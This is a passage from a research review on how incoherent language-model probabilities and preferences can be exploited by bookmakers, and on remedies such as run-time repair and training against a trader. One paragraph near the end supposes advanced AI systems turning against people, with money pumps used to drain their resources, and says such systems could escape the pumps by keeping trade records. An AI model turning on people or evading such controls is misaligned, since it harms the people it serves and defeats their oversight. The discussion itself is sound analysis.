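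These figures do not directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because the two teams studied different lotteries and counted different people. Herweg and colleagues looked for cases where a violation might be reasonable, so their 70% is probably higher than the share in everyday life. That figure is still a problem for any scheme that treats each violation as an error to fix. A program that "corrected" someone's choice of Y would slightly improve their chances of winning money but expose them to a regret they had chosen to avoid.

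### What inconsistency costs people

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2016 that incoherence does people little harm in practice. To exploit someone's inconsistent preferences, a trader has to find out what they are, make the right offers in the right order and hope that the person doesn't notice. The experiments that actually exploited people partly support this view, since preference reversals subsided once people faced such trades. Laibson and Yariv showed that competition between traders can also protect people whose preferences stay inconsistent.

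However, some inconsistencies cost money even when no clever trader exploits them. Someone who values the long shot at $6 may pay that to an ordinary seller and get back an average of $3.85. The seller doesn't need to know that they would have preferred the safer bet. Choosing Y over X also loses an average of 36 cents, since Y pays €9.42 on average and X pays €9.78. A person who chooses Y to avoid regret may consider that money well spent, but someone who misread the table has wasted it.

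## How exploitable are language models, and what reduces it?

Researchers can test language models for incoherence much more thoroughly than they can test people, because a model can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions without getting tired. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next return was to fall in a certain range. They built 14 claims from four basic ranges and asked about each in a new session.

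If the models' answers are treated as prices for bets, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit. On $100 of bets, that profit averaged about 21 cents against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and $19.94 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Rounding could account for at most half a cent. Even GPT-OSS-120B would have lost at least $1 on 6 of the 100 stock-days.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. But a more capable model could be better at both, so this does not show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

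Incoherence grew when the claims had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks together, adding claims such as "both returns are below −1". This raised the average profit, but adding claims can never lower it, so they also compared sets of eight claims each. In some sets, the probabilities of four claims had to add up to the probability of a fifth. Those sets were still more exploitable than sets without that connection, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

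### The same question in different words

Irrelevant remarks can make a model much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added user notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic and one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. This is possibly because such notes pull every answer in the same direction. If a note raises the probabilities the model gives to both a claim and its negation, the two will add up to more than 1.

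Relevant information did not reliably help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then use its judgment made it much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made it less coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar tested several ways to reduce the incoherence, though only on GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 claims in one query reduced it almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. Asking about a claim and its negation together also helped, but pairing claims with weaker logical connections made it worse. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Random variation is therefore not the main problem for this model. It can apply the rules of probability when it is given related claims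 together, but often violates them when it is given only one. A user with one question will not usually supply the other 13.

Changing the language can also have a large effect. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, by Daniel Dragonevskiy, reports tests on four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median exploitability was below 0.03 for every model. Dragonevskiy then asked about the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. A bookmaker trading between the two could guarantee an average profit of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model. Since the stake is split between buying and selling, a profit of 0.15 means the two answers differed by 0.30.

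*From Prompts to Posteriors* defines extensionality as the requirement that probabilities depend on events, not on the words used to describe them. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model met this standard almost perfectly for capital cities but failed badly on mountain heights and river lengths, where its median exploitability was above 0.4.

Dragonevskiy traces the problem to training on text by people who disagree. Suppose half of the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. A bookmaker can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in formal language, buy it back for 20 cents in informal language, and keep 60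 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because style does indicate which author wrote the text. But when a user has chosen the style, it is no evidence about the claim.

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), Asher and Bhar identify a different cause. They argue that, under minimal conditions, a language model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to less than 1, so a bookmaker can exploit the model even without rephrasing the question.

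### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Preference cycles seem to be rarer than incoherent probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on pairs of gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people. They collected 60,000 choices, and 11 of their 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and 7 involved a single model.

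A model can pass these tests and still be exploited by traders. In half of the comparisons, Song and colleagues tested whether the choices could have come from transitive rankings drawn at random, and this description fit most of the models best. But a model that draws a new ranking for each trade can still complete a cycle, like the person in the earlier example whose ranking changed from day to day.

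*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how 12 models chose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model avoided investments with both a lower expected return and a higher risk. On a transitivity scale where 1 means no preference cycles, four models scored 1, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

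The same models were sensitive to how Buchanan and Foster presented the options. When both options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly they preferred one of those two to the other. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position from their transitivity scores by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging. A trader could instead put the option it wanted to sell in the favoured position. Buchanan and Foster expect position to change a model's choice only when the model is close to indifferent, which would limit the trader's profit on each trade.

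All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose a user asks for a choice between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and a 13% return with one of 40%. By these estimates, Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of about 0.003, would favour the riskier investment, and Ministral 3, at about 0.011, would favour the safer one. Each choice can be part of a consistent set of preferences, but a user who left the decision to the model might not know which preferences it would apply.

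Results on expected utility theory as a whole are harder to reconcile. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied its axioms, whereas Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) also found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested the values that Mazeika's team had described. Differences in how much the models reasoned before answering may explain part of the disagreement, since Tak's team found that models followed the axioms much more closely when they reasoned at greater length. Song's and Buchanan's teams made models choose with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so their results describe choices made without written reasoning.

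Results from shopping tests are more favourable. Andrews, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average on Afriat's efficiency index, better than people in similar experiments. However, these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, substantially reduced its consistency.

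### Correcting answers at run time

One remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, describes a program called ArbitrageForecaster that works in this way:

1. It takes a question and generates logically related ones. For "Will it rain tomorrow?", it might add "Will it stay dry tomorrow?"
2. It asks an ordinary language model for a probability for each.
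3. It replaces the answers with nearby ones that leave no arbitrage. For example, 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain would become roughly 0.6 and 0.4.
4. It moves on to the next kind of logical check, starting from the corrected answer.

The fourth step needs weights because later checks would otherwise count for too much. Suppose the model's direct answer is 0.7, the first check implies 0.5, and the second implies 0.4. Averaging the first two gives 0.6, and averaging that with 0.4 gives 0.5, so the last check has as much influence as the first two values combined. If the program gives the 0.6 twice the weight of the 0.4, the result is 0.53, the average of all three.

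Even so, the corrected answers may not be coherent with each other. To answer the question about rain, the program compares it with "no rain". To answer the question about no rain, the program compares it with the negation of "no rain", which may be worded differently from the original question. The two corrections match only if the model treats a double negation like the original claim. Paleka and colleagues therefore expected the method to work especially well for negation. Their preliminary results for negation were very good, but they did not run a full-scale experiment with every kind of check.

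The method also has a recursive version, which corrects the related answers in the same way before using them. If correcting each answer requires one related answer, and that answer needs correcting too, the number of calls to the model doubles with each level of recursion, reaching 1,024 after ten levels.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) also propose processing a model's outputs. According to Andrews, they constructed Dutch books and money pumps to show that inconsistent models are directly exploitable. The AIA Forecaster system has a supervising agent reconcile different forecasts of the same event before it answers.

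All these methods correct a model's answers without changing the model, so a developer can use them with a model it cannot retrain. But a user who asks the underlying model directly will still get the original inconsistency, and the program has to repeat the work for each new question.

### Training a model against a trader

Andrews proposes that developers instead turn representation theorems into penalties for training. A program would invent choice problems, collect the model's answers, and measure how far they are from anything a rational agent could have given. Nobody would need to know the right answers. Andrews describes three penalties:

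- For probabilities, the penalty is the model's exploitability.
- For purchases, it is the shortfall of Afriat's index from 1. Andrews proves that with random prices, the index almost surely falls below 1 whenever there is a violation, provided the model spends its whole budget and treats each shopping trip separately.
- For investments that depend on uncertain events, it measures how far the choices are from fitting any single set of probabilities combined with any single utility function that is never risk-seeking.

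The third penalty can detect problems that the other two miss. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay out if it rains and tickets that pay out if it stays dry. When both cost 50 cents, it buys more rain tickets. When rain tickets cost 40 cents and dry tickets cost 60, it buys more dry tickets. If the model isn't risk-seeking, no single forecast fits both choices, because the first implies that rain is at least as likely as dry weather and the second implies that dry weather is at least 1.5 times as likely as rain.

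Andrews sets out these penalties without training a model on them. Dragonevskiy did train models, using a penalty equal to the profit of a trader who bets against their answers. The trader looked for a claim and negation that did not add up to 1, and for different answers to the same claim in Russian and English. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared ten training runs with the trader to ten that trained the model only to answer factual questions:

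| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts and against a trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability on negation pairs (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Exploitability between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training against the trader removed almost all the incoherence on negation and more than half of the incoherence between formats. Accuracy also rose, but almost entirely because of training on facts, since the runs without a trader improved nearly as much.

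The improvement on negation also did not come entirely from the trader. The runs with a trader included a second penalty, on squared error for claims whose truth was known. With this second penalty alone, exploitability on negation pairs fell to 0.118. Between formats, the second penalty alone did not reduce exploitability, so the improvement there came from the trader.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the hand-written trader with a small neural network that had to find profitable bets itself. Given four genuine arbitrage opportunities and four decoys, all unlabeled, the network learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine ones. The model trained with this network became about as coherent as the one trained with the original trader. This matters for ordinary text because no designer can list all its logical connections in advance.

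### Repair and training compared

Dragonevskiy also tested run-time repair on the model before any training. A program replaced the model's answers on 206 pairs of real-world claims with the nearest coherent probabilities. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

Accuracy can fall even though projection always lowers squared error, because accuracy here depends only on whether the model gives the right answer more probability than the wrong one. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.15 in another. Projection moves both to 0.35, which lowers the total squared error from 0.925 to 0.845 but also reduces the number of correct answers from one to zero.

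These results favour training, but the comparison is uneven. The program repaired a model that was answering at close to chance, while each trained model had up to 1,000 training steps, which taught it facts as well as coherence.

A fairer test would apply the same projection to a model trained only on facts and compare the result, on the same claims, with a model trained against the trader.

Other evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast real events, and that its arbitrage violations fell even though the training did not target them. Dragonevskiy's models became slightly less coherent when trained on facts alone. One difference is that training on facts pushed these models towards a definite yes or no, which does little to train them to express doubt consistently.

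### Coherent answers that mean nothing

A model can avoid being exploited by a trader without learning anything, for example by giving every claim and every negation a probability of 0.5. In Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, which had no penalty for squared error, two of the four runs became coherent but did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Some models that failed in this way gave 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but no longer corresponded to the truth.

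Adding the squared-error penalty made such failures less common, and 8 of the 10 runs in the main experiment met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. With the 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the standard. Four later runs with different settings all stayed accurate, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

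Low exploitability can be misleading even in a model that has had no such training. The 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent within each question format, but Dragonevskiy found that its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, including on claims about invented people and objects. Many of those claims should have received a probability near 0.5. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one side of every question can easily satisfy the probability axioms, so part of the apparent gain in coherence with size was only a gain in confidence. SmolLM3, from a different family, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, which suggests that the problem does not affect every model.

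All these training results come from a single author and from small models. The successful method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), where it halved exploitability between formats and raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.2%. It mostly carried over to a phrasing of negation that was absent from the training data. But the test claims came from the same templates as the training claims, and these experiments don't establish whether the method would work on ordinary text or on a model hundreds of times larger.

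### Can a next-word predictor be coherent at all?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that scaling up language models cannot make them unexploitable. A language model calculates how likely each possible answer is to come next, then gives the most likely one or picks one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein thinks this differs fundamentally from estimating how likely an event is.

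In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both happen, and the model spreads its probability over three forecasts:

| Forecast | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent. The model gives the most likely answer to each question, which is 30% for A and 40% for B. But for "A or B" it answers 30%, because the second and third forecasts both give 30% and together have a weight of 0.6. With tickets that pay $100, it will buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure between the same forecasts could average them, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", and lose nothing.

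The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 to each of the rankings B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. The rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore have cyclic preferences, although every ranking it draws on is transitive.

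One of three replies Goldstein considers is that a model can stay coherent within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. If it has already said 30% for A and 40% for B, the natural continuation for "A or B" is 70%. Goldstein accepts this, but suggests that the rational agent would then be the conversation rather than the model, and would disappear when the conversation ended. Andrews and Sarkar's result for all 14 claims together supports the reply, at least for short lists of claims. But coherence within a conversation does not protect a model whose customers bet against it in separate conversations.

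Another reply is that the model may have coherent beliefs inside it even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein objects that such internal states do not guide action the way beliefs do. This dispute matters little for exploitability, because a trader deals only with the model's answers.

The remaining reply is that the model's probabilities over answers need not have the pattern the argument requires. The model could put nearly all its probability on one forecast, or adjust its answer for "A or B" to fit its answers for A and B. Goldstein responds that training discourages this, because text by many people contains many opinions and a good predictor has to reflect them.

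That response is strong for a model that only predicts text, but weaker for one that developers have trained further. Goldstein treats such training as irrelevant, although it can concentrate a model's probabilities on a single answer. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 95% of its answers exactly, which would be unexpected if it were dividing its probability among several forecasts. It was still incoherent, so its mistakes probably have some other cause. A model that reasons in writing could also list the three forecasts and average them before answering, as the person in the example does. Goldstein has shown how next-word prediction can produce incoherence, but not that every way of training or using a language model must produce it.

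Goldstein also sees a possible benefit in exploitability. If advanced AI systems turned against people, people might use money pumps to take the systems' resources. Keeping conversations short would help, since a system could not then use its earlier answers to become consistent. This defence would be fragile, because a system could escape many pumps if it kept a record of its trades or if its developers had already trained it against traders for commercial reasons.

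### Coherence and good goals

Making a model harder to exploit does not make its goals better. Andrews points out that a model that satisfied every axiom would act on some probabilities and a utility function, but both could be terrible. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent but sometimes had unappealing goals.

Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows that two models can both be coherent and still have very different attitudes to risk. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), one to be almost neutral to risk (β = 0.0001) and one to be clearly averse (β = 0.0045). On new investments, the copies' estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. Both scored above 0.95 for transitivity and never chose an investment that was worse on both risk and return. Given a choice between the 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and the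 13% return with one of 40%, the first copy would favour the riskier investment and the second the safer one. A cautious saver who relied on the first copy could lose a great deal of money even if all its choices were consistent.
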